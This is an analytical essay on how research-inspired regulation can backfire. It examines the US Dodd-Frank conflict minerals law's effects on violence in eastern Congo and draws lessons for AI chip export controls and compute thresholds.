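# When research-inspired regulation backfires: lessons for AI chip export controls and compute thresholds

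## What backfire is, and how research turns into rules

In 2010 the US Congress passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act to cut the income that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo drew from minerals. It required companies to disclose their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the region. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) tracked the violence through 2022 in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* and found that the law had not reduced it, but had instead spread fighting across the territories with gold mines.

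A rule backfires when it leaves the harm it targets larger, in total, than it would have been without the rule. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) used the same word in *More legislation, more violence?* when describing the first statistical results on the Congo law. The possibility of backfire now matters for US export controls on AI chips and for compute thresholds, the amounts of computing above which an AI model or its developer takes on legal duties. Both kinds of rule rest partly on research findings, and both restrict something measurable in the hope of reducing harms that officials mostly cannot measure.

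### Backfire and the outcomes people mistake for it

Most rules that disappoint do not backfire. In leakage, part of the targeted activity continues, which weakens the rule but does not necessarily make matters worse than having no rule. In displacement, the activity or the harm moves to a place, product, route or group that the rule does not cover. In substitution, the restricted party replaces what it can no longer buy with its own or a third party's product. A side effect is harm to something the rule does not target. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, warns that denying countries chips gives them reasons to smuggle, to find training methods that need less computing and to build their own supply chains. Smuggled chips would be leakage, and home-grown chips would be substitution.

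Whether a rule has worked can depend entirely on which harms are counted. Suppose a law penalises trade in tin from mines under armed control, to reduce attacks on civilians.

| Per year | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks near tin mines | 100 | 60 |
| Attacks near gold mines | 50 | 110 |
| All attacks | 150 | 170 |
| Miners out of work | 1,000 | 9,000 |

An official who counts only attacks near tin mines can report a 40% fall, but someone who counts all attacks will find a 13% rise and conclude that the law backfired. The 8,000 extra miners out of work are a side effect, because the law was never meant to protect jobs. Attacks rose by 60 near gold mines and fell by 40 near tin mines, so the violence grew as it moved. That can happen when groups that each held a tin mine start fighting over the same gold mine. Had attacks near gold mines risen only to 80, the total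 would have been 140, down from 150. Displacement would have offset three quarters of the reduction near tin mines, but the law would still have reduced violence overall, and whether that was worth 8,000 jobs would be a matter of judgement.

The middle column shows what would have happened without the law (the counterfactual), which nobody observes. If there had been 180 attacks in the year before the law, a before-and-after comparison would show a fall to 170, even though the law added 20 attacks.

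A disagreement like this occurred over Congo. Two years after the law passed, advocacy groups credited it with helping to cut armed groups' profits from tin, tantalum and tungsten by 65%. The economists Parker and Vadheim, who quote that figure, measured violent conflict instead and found that the law had increased it. They also point out that gold escaped the restrictions in practice because it is easier to hide and smuggle. The two claims could both be true, because the 65% figure doesn't include gold or measure deaths.

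### From a finding to a rule

A finding usually reaches the law in stages, and it tends to lose information at each one. Researchers publish a study, someone summarizes it, and campaigners take the summary to legislators, who write a statute. An agency then turns the statute into detailed rules, and firms decide how to respond.

When research turns into rules, the conditions attached to its findings are often the first thing lost. In the early 1980s, an experiment in Minneapolis found that arresting suspects in minor domestic violence cases deterred them from reoffending. Its published recommendations opposed mandatory arrest laws, but 15 states, and eventually 28, went on to adopt them. In a survey covering police departments in 117 cities, over a third of respondents said the experiment had influenced their policy. Later trials found that arrest reduced reoffending among suspects with jobs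 and increased it among suspects without them, a difference that one city's average could not reveal. In *Humility Is a Virtue*, Lempert recalled warning in 1984 that publicity for the findings may have been premature, and that police departments acting on them may have adopted a practice that does more harm than good.

Uncertainty also tends to get lost as research turns into rules, and there is some direct evidence of this. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which policymakers, practitioners and researchers saw the results of impact evaluations. Participants changed their minds more on good news than on bad, and paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how imprecise an estimate is. Nakajima (2021) asked education officials in US state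 and local agencies to choose between hypothetical studies. They sensibly preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference for experiments over observational studies, even though an experiment is usually much better evidence that a policy caused a result. Both were research exercises with no statute at stake, so they show a tendency but not its effect on any particular law.

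Dissent tends to drop out at the advocacy stage, where complicated arguments are hard to fit into a short message. *How Dodd-Frank Is Failing Congo* describes how campaigners condensed a chain of claims about smuggling, militias and sexual violence into the idea that minerals in iPhones cause rape, and how ideas like this helped to shape Section 1502. According to Rockmore and colleagues, critics argued from the outset that the law misread the causes of the conflict and that the poverty following a boycott could make the violence worse.

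Firms then decide how to respond, and they may go further than the law requires. Congress had written a disclosure requirement for conflict minerals, but a good part of the industry treated it as a reason to avoid suppliers that might be linked to the conflict. By 2011, two coalitions of electronics companies had announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not show their minerals were unconnected to the conflict. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, finished its detailed rule in 2012 and required the first filings in 2014.

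*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces a similar path in AI policy. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI found that the performance of language models improves predictably as developers increase model size, data and training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. Ben Buchanan, a national security scholar, then argued that compute gave the United States unusually strong leverage, because advanced chips come from few places and officials can control their export. By October 2022 the government was restricting chips by their performance, and a later executive order set reporting requirements for models above a compute threshold. Other researchers had objected that the amount of compute doesn't measure a system's reasoning ability or the harm it could do in practice. Gupta and Reddie object most to how the meaning of compute changed. It began as a practical bottleneck for building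 frontier models and came to stand for the danger that AI would become a weapon. They are critics of the policy, and their account is better evidence of the sequence of ideas than of how much the papers influenced the officials who wrote the rules.

### Bad research, simplified research and bad proxies

A rule built this way sometimes goes wrong because the research was wrong. If Congo's armed groups were fighting mainly over land or political power, cutting mineral income would not have brought peace, however well Congress had drafted the law.

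In other cases, the error comes from simplifying sound research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that compute in the main phase of training strongly predicts how well a model guesses the next piece of text. Compute predicts average scores across many tasks less strongly, and it does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. "More compute makes more capable models" is a fair summary of these findings, but it can mislead a regulator who is worried about an individual task, such as helping with a cyberattack.

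Lawmakers can also read good research carefully and still write a rule around the wrong quantity. Laws often use a proxy, something measurable that takes the place of what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails. The idea comes from AI safety research, where engineers distinguish the behaviour they want from a system, the goal they write down, and the behaviour they get. For a law, these correspond to its purpose, its text, and its effects once courts and agencies have applied it.

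No proxy is perfect, but an imperfect one can still be the right choice. A 55 mph speed limit is overinclusive, because it forbids some safe driving, and underinclusive, because it permits some dangerous driving. But police can enforce it much more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. Problems arise when a proxy becomes a steadily worse match for what it stands for. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, which the government raised from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then engineers could link ordinary machines into clusters more powerful than most supercomputers, so buyers could get around any limit by buying many small computers.

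The measure nevertheless stayed in force until 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce concluded that it no longer met national security objectives, in part because it treated cheap mass-market machines much like special-order ones of greater military value. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls these controls ineffective and perhaps counterproductive. The case that they were ineffective is strong, but showing that they backfired would require evidence that foreign militaries ended up with more computing power than they would have had with no controls. The article shows that American firms lost sales, which is a side effect rather than backfire.

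Each of these faults needs a different remedy, so it matters which one a rule has. A false finding calls for new research and perhaps repeal, while for an oversimplified finding, restoring the missing conditions may be enough. A proxy that no longer tracks what it stood for needs a new number or a new measure, which more evidence about the original finding won't provide.

### The two AI policies

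An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls in the United States. They cover advanced AI chips, and a central aim has been to slow China's military modernisation. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks export controls as the most fully implemented way to govern AI through its hardware.

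The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in effect defines TPP as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is how many binary digits are in each number the chip multiplies. The main limit for data-centre chips is a TPP of 4,800. A chip reaches it at 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so a designer gains nothing by quoting speeds at a different precision.

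The H100, a widely used AI chip, makes a convenient example. NVIDIA, its maker, lists a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and the rule does not count it. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

This is more than three times the limit.

Compute thresholds apply to models instead of chips. They are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report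 incidents.

There is a simple formula for estimating the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues show that a more detailed calculation gives a result only about 6% higher. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an official example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

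The two measures are linked because training compute comes from chips, which typically run at 20% to 60% of their peak speed during training. At 40%, a single H100 working with 16-bit numbers would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, while 16,000 of them would need about ten weeks, so officials who want to limit large-scale training look at large quantities of chips. Each measure is at least two steps away from any harm. TPP is a proxy for a chip's usefulness in AI, which is a proxy for what a foreign military might do with it, and training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues regard compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, but they warn that its connection with capability has weakened as developers get more out of models after the main phase of training.

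### What "research-inspired" can fairly mean

Research can change officials' minds. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other local officials would pay out of their own pockets to learn the results of impact evaluations, and that they revised their beliefs when they learned them. This doesn't show that research caused any particular law. Campaigners pushed for Section 1502, and the chip controls have had commercial as well as strategic motives.

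The export controls also have commercial aims, as documents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) show. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. In a press statement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Gupta and Reddie see this as a drift from security to competitiveness, which was possible because nobody had defined the harm precisely. BIS presents American leadership in AI as a security goal in its own right, and on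 that view the supply conditions belong in the rule.

A fair test of whether research inspired a rule is whether the rule would look different without the finding. Both AI policies pass. Without the scaling research, it is hard to see why a law would count FLOP, or why anyone would expect so much from restricting chips. The cap on shipments to China is trade policy that did not come from this research, so any damage it does should not be attributed to the scaling papers.

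## Writing down how a rule is meant to work: the US conflict minerals law

To find out whether a rule worked, researchers need a written account of how it should work, step by step, so that they can compare each step with what happened. For Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the account has four steps:

1. Companies listed on US stock exchanges disclose whether their products contain minerals that may have funded armed groups in Congo.
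2. To avoid having to report such minerals, they stop buying them, so demand for tainted ore falls.
3. Armed groups earn less.
4. With less money, armed groups commit less violence.

Congress wrote down only the two ends of this chain and left out the steps between them. The text, as reproduced in IARCP's *Dodd Frank Act Section 1502*, opens with the view that the mineral trade was "helping to finance conflict characterized by extreme levels of violence", and then moves on to disclosure.

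It was also unclear whose income the law should reduce. According to Rockmore and colleagues, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thought Congress was targeting non-state armed groups. In *The Dodd Frank Act's Section 1502 on conflict minerals*, the campaign group Global Witness, which lobbied for the law, included the national army as well as the rebels. This difference mattered within months, when Congolese soldiers took over mines that had previously had no armed presence. The takeover counted as a failure under Global Witness's reading but not under the SEC's.

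### Where the idea came from

During the Second Congo War (1998–2003), a UN panel of experts documented how companies and armed groups were exploiting Congo's natural resources. According to Africa Is a Country's *Resources and rape* (2018), the panel's reports linked this exploitation to the continuation of the war, but did not single out coltan, the ore that contains tantalum, or connect minerals to sexual violence.

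Economists had a more general theory, the "resource curse", which holds that valuable resources can make badly governed countries more violent. Resources give armed groups something to fight over, and selling them pays for soldiers and weapons. But research in this field also described how a higher price can reduce violence when a resource employs many people, because it gives them better work than fighting. A lower price then makes joining a militia more attractive. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2014) cites evidence from Colombia, where higher oil prices went with more conflict in oil regions and higher coffee prices with less conflict in coffee regions. Mining in eastern Congo is more like coffee than oil, because people dig with hand tools and almost no machinery. So the same research gave a reason to expect that cutting demand would increase violence.

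Campaigners drew less on this research than on the precedent of the Kimberley Process, an international diamond certification scheme that began in 2003. The Enough Project, a Washington campaign group, credited the movement behind the scheme with helping to end wars in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Angola. Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, disputes this. Angola's war ended after government forces killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi in 2002, and Sierra Leone's ended with a military stalemate and a UN force of 17,500. Liberia's president resigned in 2003 under diplomatic pressure and after a series of rebel victories.

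Enough's early papers on Congo, from 2007 onwards, contained little or nothing about minerals. That changed in April 2009, when its founder, John Prendergast, published a strategy paper connecting mobile phones to sexual violence in Congo. Seay reports that news coverage and donations then rose sharply. A bill introduced that November would have sent government-approved auditors to the mines, required importers to certify their minerals, and provided help for mining communities. The bill never left committee, but in mid-2010 its supporters got a different version into the Dodd-Frank Act. This version made companies responsible for the checking and left out the help for mining communities.

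### How far scholars of Congo agreed

Few scholars disputed that minerals helped pay for the fighting. The anthropologist Stephen Jackson wrote in 2003 that coltan both financed violence and gave people a reason for it, but added that the war had not begun with economic aims. Congo Research Group's *Five misconceptions about the Congo conflict* traces the conflict's start in 1996 to the collapse of the state, the aftermath of the Rwandan genocide, and local disputes over land, citizenship and power. The warring parties became more heavily involved in minerals with the coltan boom of 1999.

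*Dangerous tales* (Autesserre, 2012) considers why the mineral explanation became so popular anyway. Journalists, campaigners and officials need simple stories, and three came to dominate discussion of Congo: minerals caused the violence, the rape of women and girls was its main consequence, and a stronger state was the solution. Autesserre argues that policies built on these stories made human rights abuses worse. Verweijen and Vogel add that the mineral story gives foreign audiences a culprit, a personal connection through their phones, and an easy remedy.

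Critics and later commentators often cite Autesserre's figure that only about 8% of Congo's conflicts concern natural resources. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't weight conflicts by deaths and because a group fighting over land can still pay its soldiers with tin. Not everyone in the region shared the scholars' view, either. The ICGLR, an organisation of governments in the Great Lakes region, called natural resources one of the root causes of instability, though it also complained about the law's economic effects. Still, Stoop and colleagues, writing in Good Authority, say that most Congo scholars criticised the legislation, and many of them signed an open letter in 2014.

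Cutting off mineral income might have stopped a war that began over land, if armed groups had no other way to pay their fighters. The campaigners' case therefore depended on what armed groups could earn elsewhere and what they would do when the money ran short, rather than on whether minerals had caused the war.

### From disclosure to lower demand

The law gave the SEC 270 days, until April 2011, to write detailed rules. The SEC missed that deadline by more than a year. Parker and Vadheim cite an estimate that the requirements would affect at least 6,000 listed companies. Companies using the minerals would have to find out which country the minerals came from and, where that raised concerns, trace them back through smelters and traders. The SEC estimated the cost at $71.2 million. Researchers at Tulane University estimated it at $7.93 billion because they included suppliers' work all the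 way back to the mine.

Buyers had the cheaper option of leaving the region. The law covered Congo and every country bordering it, and according to the International Tin Association's *The Dodd-Frank 'Conflict Minerals' Law (1502)*, companies tended to avoid the whole area, including ore that could have been traced to a conflict-free mine. Surveyors who mapped the region's mines before the law had found armed groups or soldiers at only about half of them. The law was supposed to separate conflict-free ore from tainted ore, but it reduced demand for both.

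Congo's government made the shock larger. President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema from 11 September 2010 to 10 March 2011, saying that he wanted to remove "mafia groups" from the industry. Nobody outside the government knows exactly why he did it. Seay suspects that he wanted to look active on security before an election, but argues that he would not have acted without the American law. The timing supports that argument, but it is still an inference. If Kabila would have imposed the ban anyway, some of the harm that people attribute to Section 1502 was his doing.

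Three weeks after the ban ended, the electronics industry's tracing scheme took effect, and smelters had to show that their ore was conflict-free. Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, could not guarantee this and stopped buying there. North Kivu's tin exports fell by 90%, and only three of Goma's 25 exporters kept operating. Some Chinese companies continued to buy, at discounts of up to 80% on world prices. Africa in Fact reports that the price paid to miners of tin, tantalum and tungsten (the "3Ts") fell from $8 a kilogram to less than $2, before recovering to between $3 and $4.

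So demand did fall, but it fell before any company had filed a disclosure, and mostly because of a boycott that the law did not require. The harm to miners was large, although nobody measured it well. Local activists told Seay that between one and two million people in the mining sector were out of work, while an earlier estimate put the total number of miners in the five eastern provinces at 710,000 to 860,000. Many miners moved to gold. Marketplace's *The long arms of a U.S. law reach Congo* (2014) cites a World Bank-funded estimate that four out of five of Congo's small-scale miners were working in gold by then.

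### From lower demand to lower income, and how gold escaped

Section 1502 also applied to gold, which is much harder to trace. At 2012 prices, a million dollars' worth of gold weighed about 19 kilograms, while the same value of tin weighed nearly 50 tonnes. *From Congress to Congo* (Bafilemba, Lezhnev and Zingg Wimmer, 2012), a report for the Enough Project, describes smugglers carrying gold to Dubai in briefcases. The Kivus officially exported 23 kilograms of gold in the first part of 2012, against an estimated four to eight tons that left unofficially. Tin had to be moved in large trucks, and North Kivu's reddish ore was hard to pass off as the black ore found in Rwanda. Kabila's government also exempted gold from its mining ban. A week after the ban was announced, the mines minister said that it applied only to the 3Ts.

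Smuggling kept some of the 3T trade going too. An Enough Project witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2013) that untraceable ore now sold for a third of the price of tagged ore. This reduced what armed groups could earn, but it also meant that anyone who could tag untraceable ore would triple its value. According to a news story on Enough's 2012 report, reposted by History of Technology Timeline (2012), Rwanda's mineral exports rose by 62% between 2010 and 2011, while its mining output rose by 22%. These figures are consistent with such laundering.

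The campaigners' best-known evidence is still their figure of a 65% fall in 3T profits. Bafilemba and colleagues built this figure from four estimates:

- Production was at 65% to 80% of its 2010 level.
- About 35% of the ore went through official channels, at 25% to 35% of the 2010 price.
- The other 65% was smuggled ore, on which armed groups made 150% of the 2010 price.
- Profits were therefore about 35% of their 2010 level.

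These numbers do not fit together. Official and smuggled ore combined would have earned slightly more per tonne than in 2010:

0.35 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 1.50 ≈ 1.08

Multiplying by production of 65% to 80% gives profits of roughly 70% to 86% of the 2010 level, a fall of 14% to 30%. The result is close to the published one only if production had fallen *by* 65% to 80%. The report probably meant this, since it also described the volume of trade as very low. But the claim then depends almost entirely on an estimate of output from mines that few outsiders could visit. The report said that the law and new company policies had "helped lead to" the fall. Enough Project's press release, *Congo Rebels Earn Less from Conflict Minerals, Threaten Smuggling* (2012), shortened this to "led to".

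Even if the 65% figure is right, extra income from gold could have offset the loss. Enough estimated that in 2008 armed groups made about $134 million from the 3Ts and $50 million from gold. If their 3T income fell by 65%, or $87 million, their gold income would have had to nearly triple, to $137 million, to make up the difference. Nobody has shown that it rose that much by 2012. But gold production was booming, and in 2016 UN experts named gold as the most significant source of money for armed groups, as quoted in Enough Project's *Progress and Challenges on Conflict Minerals*.

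### From lower income to less violence

Seay objects mainly to the last step. Eastern Congo was already full of cheap weapons, so armed groups spent most of their mineral money on wages, food and other necessities for fighters and their families. They could all replace much of that money by taxing villages, roads, charcoal and timber. One rebel group, the FDLR, got as much as 75% of its income from minerals, mostly gold, but others got far less. Seay told Marketplace that M23, a rebel group that took up arms in 2012, collected between $200,000 and $400,000 a month by taxing trade at a single border post. A group that loses its mine still has to feed its soldiers, and may take more from civilians to do so.

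Parker and Vadheim model this worry using an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A roving bandit takes everything people have, because the next bandit would take whatever was left. A stationary bandit, who controls one place and expects to stay, does better by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves away, because his future income depends on what his victims produce. Many armed groups at Congo's mines behaved like stationary bandits. Surveyors visiting one site before the law found 12 soldiers charging each person 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs to enter. The protection these groups offered was crude, and soldiers at some mines also beat miners and extorted ore.

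In the model, people can always earn a subsistence wage by farming, so they join a mine until the after-tax earnings there are no better. The armed group makes the most money when its tax on each miner equals this wage. Each miner then digs ore worth two wages, pays one to the group and keeps the other. If the price of ore is *p* and the wage is *w*, the group's choices in each period are worth:

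taxing the mine = p² / 4w

looting the mine = p² / 2w

Looting brings in twice as much because the group also takes the miners' share, but it ruins the mine for the next period. The price is squared because a lower price makes each tonne worth less and drives miners away, so halving the price cuts the group's income to a quarter.

Suppose the wage is 1 and a mine has 100 miners. The group plans two periods ahead and values next period's income at 90% of this period's. If it leaves, it can loot 40 from farms next period. If it stays, it taxes the mine now and plans to loot it in the final period. In practice, the group keeps extending its plan by another period, so the final period never arrives.

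| | Original price | Price halved |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 100 | 25 |
| Stay and tax | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 | 25 + 0.9 × 50 = 70 |
| Loot now and leave | 200 + 0.9 × 40 = 236 | 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 86 |

The group stays at the original price but loots the mine and leaves at half the price, even though it is poorer than before. Uncertainty can have the same effect without any fall in price. A group that expects to lose the mine next period would get 100 from taxing and 200 from looting, so it loots. This is one reason violence could have risen as soon as the law passed, years before companies had to file anything.

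A group that has left its tin mine can also attack a gold mine that another group controls. In the model, such an attack is more likely as gold's value rises relative to tin's, and less likely when one side is much stronger. The result would be looting around 3T mines and battles around gold mines, which is close to what the first statistical studies reported.

Parker and Vadheim hold the number of fighters fixed, so their model applies only to the short run. Over several years, poorer armed groups might shrink, as the campaigners hoped, or they might find recruits more easily. In ITSCI's *Obama's conflict minerals law has destroyed everything* (2014), a repost of a news story, a 16-year-old called Kabesha describes joining a militia after his father's earnings from a tin mine no longer covered school fees. This is one boy's account, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

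### The campaigners' case

Supporters of the law reasonably reply to much of this that the situation before 2010 was terrible too. Toby Whitney, the congressional aide who led the drafting, told Marketplace that "it was worth some amount of dislocation" to stop the funding of a war that was killing a thousand people a day. Fidel Bafilemba of the Enough Project compared the law to quinine, which is bitter but necessary. He told critics who wanted to strengthen Congo's government first that this government had no interest in providing stability or basic services.

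They could also point to changes at the mines. By 2014 Bafilemba was claiming that 67% of mines were free of armed groups, compared with a small minority of 3T mines five years earlier. The International Peace Information Service, the Belgian institute that had mapped the mines, supported the claim, though it found that only a third of gold mines were free. The Enough Project interviewed more than 100 miners and reported that most saw the reforms as a way out of slave-like conditions. Mvemba Dizolele, who wanted the law withdrawn, accepted in CSIS's *Dodd-Frank 1502 and the Congo Crisis* that armed groups had found it harder to export minerals and raise money from the mines they controlled.

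All of this concerns income and control of mines, neither of which measures violence. Bafilemba and colleagues report that when profits fell at Bisie, a large tin mine, four networks within the army and security services turned on each other over what was left. They counted this as progress because commanders who fight over money weaken their own organisations. That may be true, but a count of violent incidents would have gone up.

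Violence after 2010 doesn't prove the critics right either. MPR News' *Apple praised for clean mineral efforts* (2012) noted that mineral exports had fallen without a matching fall in violence, and that 280,000 people had fled a new rebellion since April. Dizolele likewise argued in 2017 that Congo was no closer to peace, citing among other things the mass graves in Kasaï Central. But he traced that conflict to the government's handling of a dispute over a chief's succession, which was unrelated to tin. Both sides compared Congo with its own past, but they needed an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

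### Questions that Congress could have asked in 2010

Some observers saw the danger at the time. Pöyhönen and colleagues warned in 2010, in a passage that Parker and Vadheim quote, that the law might end up "pushing people towards conflict rather than leading them towards peace". Going through the four steps in order would have raised the same concern:

- **What will a company do if it cannot trace its ore?** Leaving the region was cheaper than tracing, and nothing in the law discouraged it.
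- **Which of these minerals fits in a briefcase?** Gold was the main product at 63% of the mines that surveyors mapped between 2008 and 2010.
- **What else can armed groups tax?** Researchers had published estimates in 2009 of how much each group depended on minerals.
- **What will a group do to the people at a mine once the mine stops paying?** Olson's work on bandits was already a decade old.
- **Who loses their income first, and what other work is there?** The 2009 bill included help for miners, so its drafters had seen this problem coming.
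- **Which figures, from which places, would show that the law was making violence worse?** An answer would have required counting attacks near gold mines, and starting before the law passed.

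## Testing whether a rule made things worse: the Congo studies

Several groups of economists have tried to estimate what would have happened in eastern Congo without Section 1502. Most used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places a rule affects with the change in places it affects less. If an election raises violence equally across the region, for example, the increase cancels out.

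The method assumes that without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount (parallel trends). Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to without it. The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group, and displacement violates this assumption.

### How displacement corrupts the comparison

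Return to the imaginary tin law, and suppose that nothing else changes when it passes. Attacks fall from 100 a year to 60 near tin mines and rise from 50 to 110 near gold mines. A researcher who uses the gold mines as the comparison group would calculate:

effect = (60 − 100) − (110 − 50) = −40 − 60 = −100

The researcher would report that the law prevented 100 attacks a year, when the total rose by 20. The mistake is to assume that, without the law, attacks near tin mines would have risen by the same 60 as near gold mines, to 160. Only 60 attacks occurred near tin mines, so the law appears to have prevented 100. Each attack that the law pushed towards gold mines increases that estimate.

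Displacement can also make a rule look worse than it is. If 20 attacks had moved from unregulated places to regulated ones, the total would be unchanged, but the estimated effect would be an increase of 40.

Researchers can limit the problem by choosing comparison places that the harm is unlikely to reach, and by adding up the harm across the whole area as a check.

### How the Congo studies work

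Parker and Vadheim set the pattern that most later studies followed. They divided eastern Congo into territories, which are about the size of US counties, and recorded whether each territory had any violent events in each month. They expected the law to matter most in the three provinces where President Kabila banned mining, so they treated every territory there as affected, plus five others with mines on a US government map of conflict zones. The rest of eastern Congo was the comparison group. They counted the treatment as starting in July 2010, when Congress passed the law.

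This design avoids the mistake in the tin and gold example, because tin and gold territories are both in the treated group. The law's effect can then differ according to the mines in a territory:

effect of the law = *a* + *b* × (number of 3T mines) + *c* × (number of gold mines)

If violence moves from tin mines to gold mines within the treated area, *c* goes up and the comparison group is unaffected. Violence that crosses the area's boundary biases the estimates. Parker and Vadheim argued, in a passage that Rockmore and colleagues quote, that such spillovers would make their estimates too low. That is right if the violence spread outwards, but if armed groups came in from elsewhere to fight over gold, the estimates would be too high. The studies can't rule this out because they count events in each place and don't follow armed groups between places.

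Gold prices could also have increased violence, because a gold mine is more worth fighting over when gold is expensive. World mineral prices roughly tripled between 2004 and 2015. The studies therefore adjust for each mineral's price in the territories that produce it, as well as for rainfall and for recent violence in and around each territory.

The data on violence come from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a nonprofit project that compiles reports from the media, aid organisations and local monitors. ACLED has no category for looting, so Parker and Vadheim searched its descriptions of attacks on civilians for words such as "loot", "steal" and "seize".

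### What the studies found

Parker and Vadheim's data covered 659 mines and ended in 2012. In the version of their study published in 2017, they found that the law had increased the probability of looting by at least 143% and made battles more likely in territories with gold.

Stoop and colleagues first repeated the analysis with the original set-up, then switched to a newer map with 2,282 mines, and then added three more years of data. The table gives the estimated change in the monthly probability of each kind of event in an average treated territory.

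| | Looting | Battles | Violence against civilians | Riots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly probability before the law | 3.7% | 12.7% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 659 mines, data to 2012 | +127% | +34% | +62% | +250% |
| 2,282 mines, data to 2012 | +89% | +42% | +52% | +200% |
| 2,282 mines, data to 2015 | no clear change | +46% | no clear change | +233% |

The figures for riots look dramatic because riots were rare. The monthly probability of a riot rose 250%, from 1.8% to 6.3%. The two increases in the bottom row are weaker evidence than most of those above them, because chance alone could produce results that strong up to one time in ten.

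By 2015, the clearest remaining effect was around gold mines. For every ten gold mines in a territory, the law increased the monthly probability of a battle by 1.2 percentage points. The average treated territory had 46.8 gold mines, and the probability before the law was 12.7%, so the increase was:

(4.68 × 1.2) / 12.7 ≈ 44%

The 44% figure is the difference in the law's effect between a territory with an average number of gold mines and one with none. It refers to the increase in the chance that a month included at least one battle, not in the number of battles or deaths. The same calculation gives 51% for looting and 28% for violence against civilians. In the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, the figure for battles was 135%.

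*Conflict Minerals* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has the longest run of data. The GAO audits federal programmes for Congress, which had ordered it to assess whether the disclosure rule was bringing peace. Its economists used data from 90 territories and cities up to the end of 2022, and found no evidence that the rule had reduced either the occurrence of violence or the number of violent events. In treated territories with an average number of gold mines, the rule was associated with a 69% increase in the monthly probability of any violent event, and a 102% increase for battles. The first figure ranged from 43% to 95% across different versions of the analysis.

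Rockmore and colleagues give the same percentages in their 2026 paper as GAO gives in its report because both present the same analysis. All four of them worked on the report, and the tables of results match. The two publications are therefore one study when counted as evidence for a conclusion.

Both documents understate the possible improvement near 3T mines. Rockmore and colleagues conclude that the law had no measurable effect there. But when they sorted treated territories by their number of 3T mines, the law's estimated effect on violence was 18 percentage points lower in those with the fewest mines than in those with none, and 14 points lower in those with the most. The main text of the paper and an appendix to GAO's report describe these results as increases in violence, but the minus signs in the tables and a footnote in the report show that they were decreases. The groups in between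 had no clear change, so the pattern is hard to interpret, but it is consistent with some improvement near 3T mines. Stoop and colleagues also found weak evidence of a small fall in looting there by 2015. They caution that miners had been leaving to mine gold, so there may have been fewer people to rob.

Bloem (2023), one of two other studies GAO describes, found that the law roughly doubled the probability of several kinds of conflict up to 2016, and that the number of workers at 3T mines fell by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join armed groups, whereas Parker and Vadheim emphasised armed groups that turned from taxing miners to looting. Both could have happened, but they call for different remedies, because paid work for former miners would reduce recruitment more than looting.

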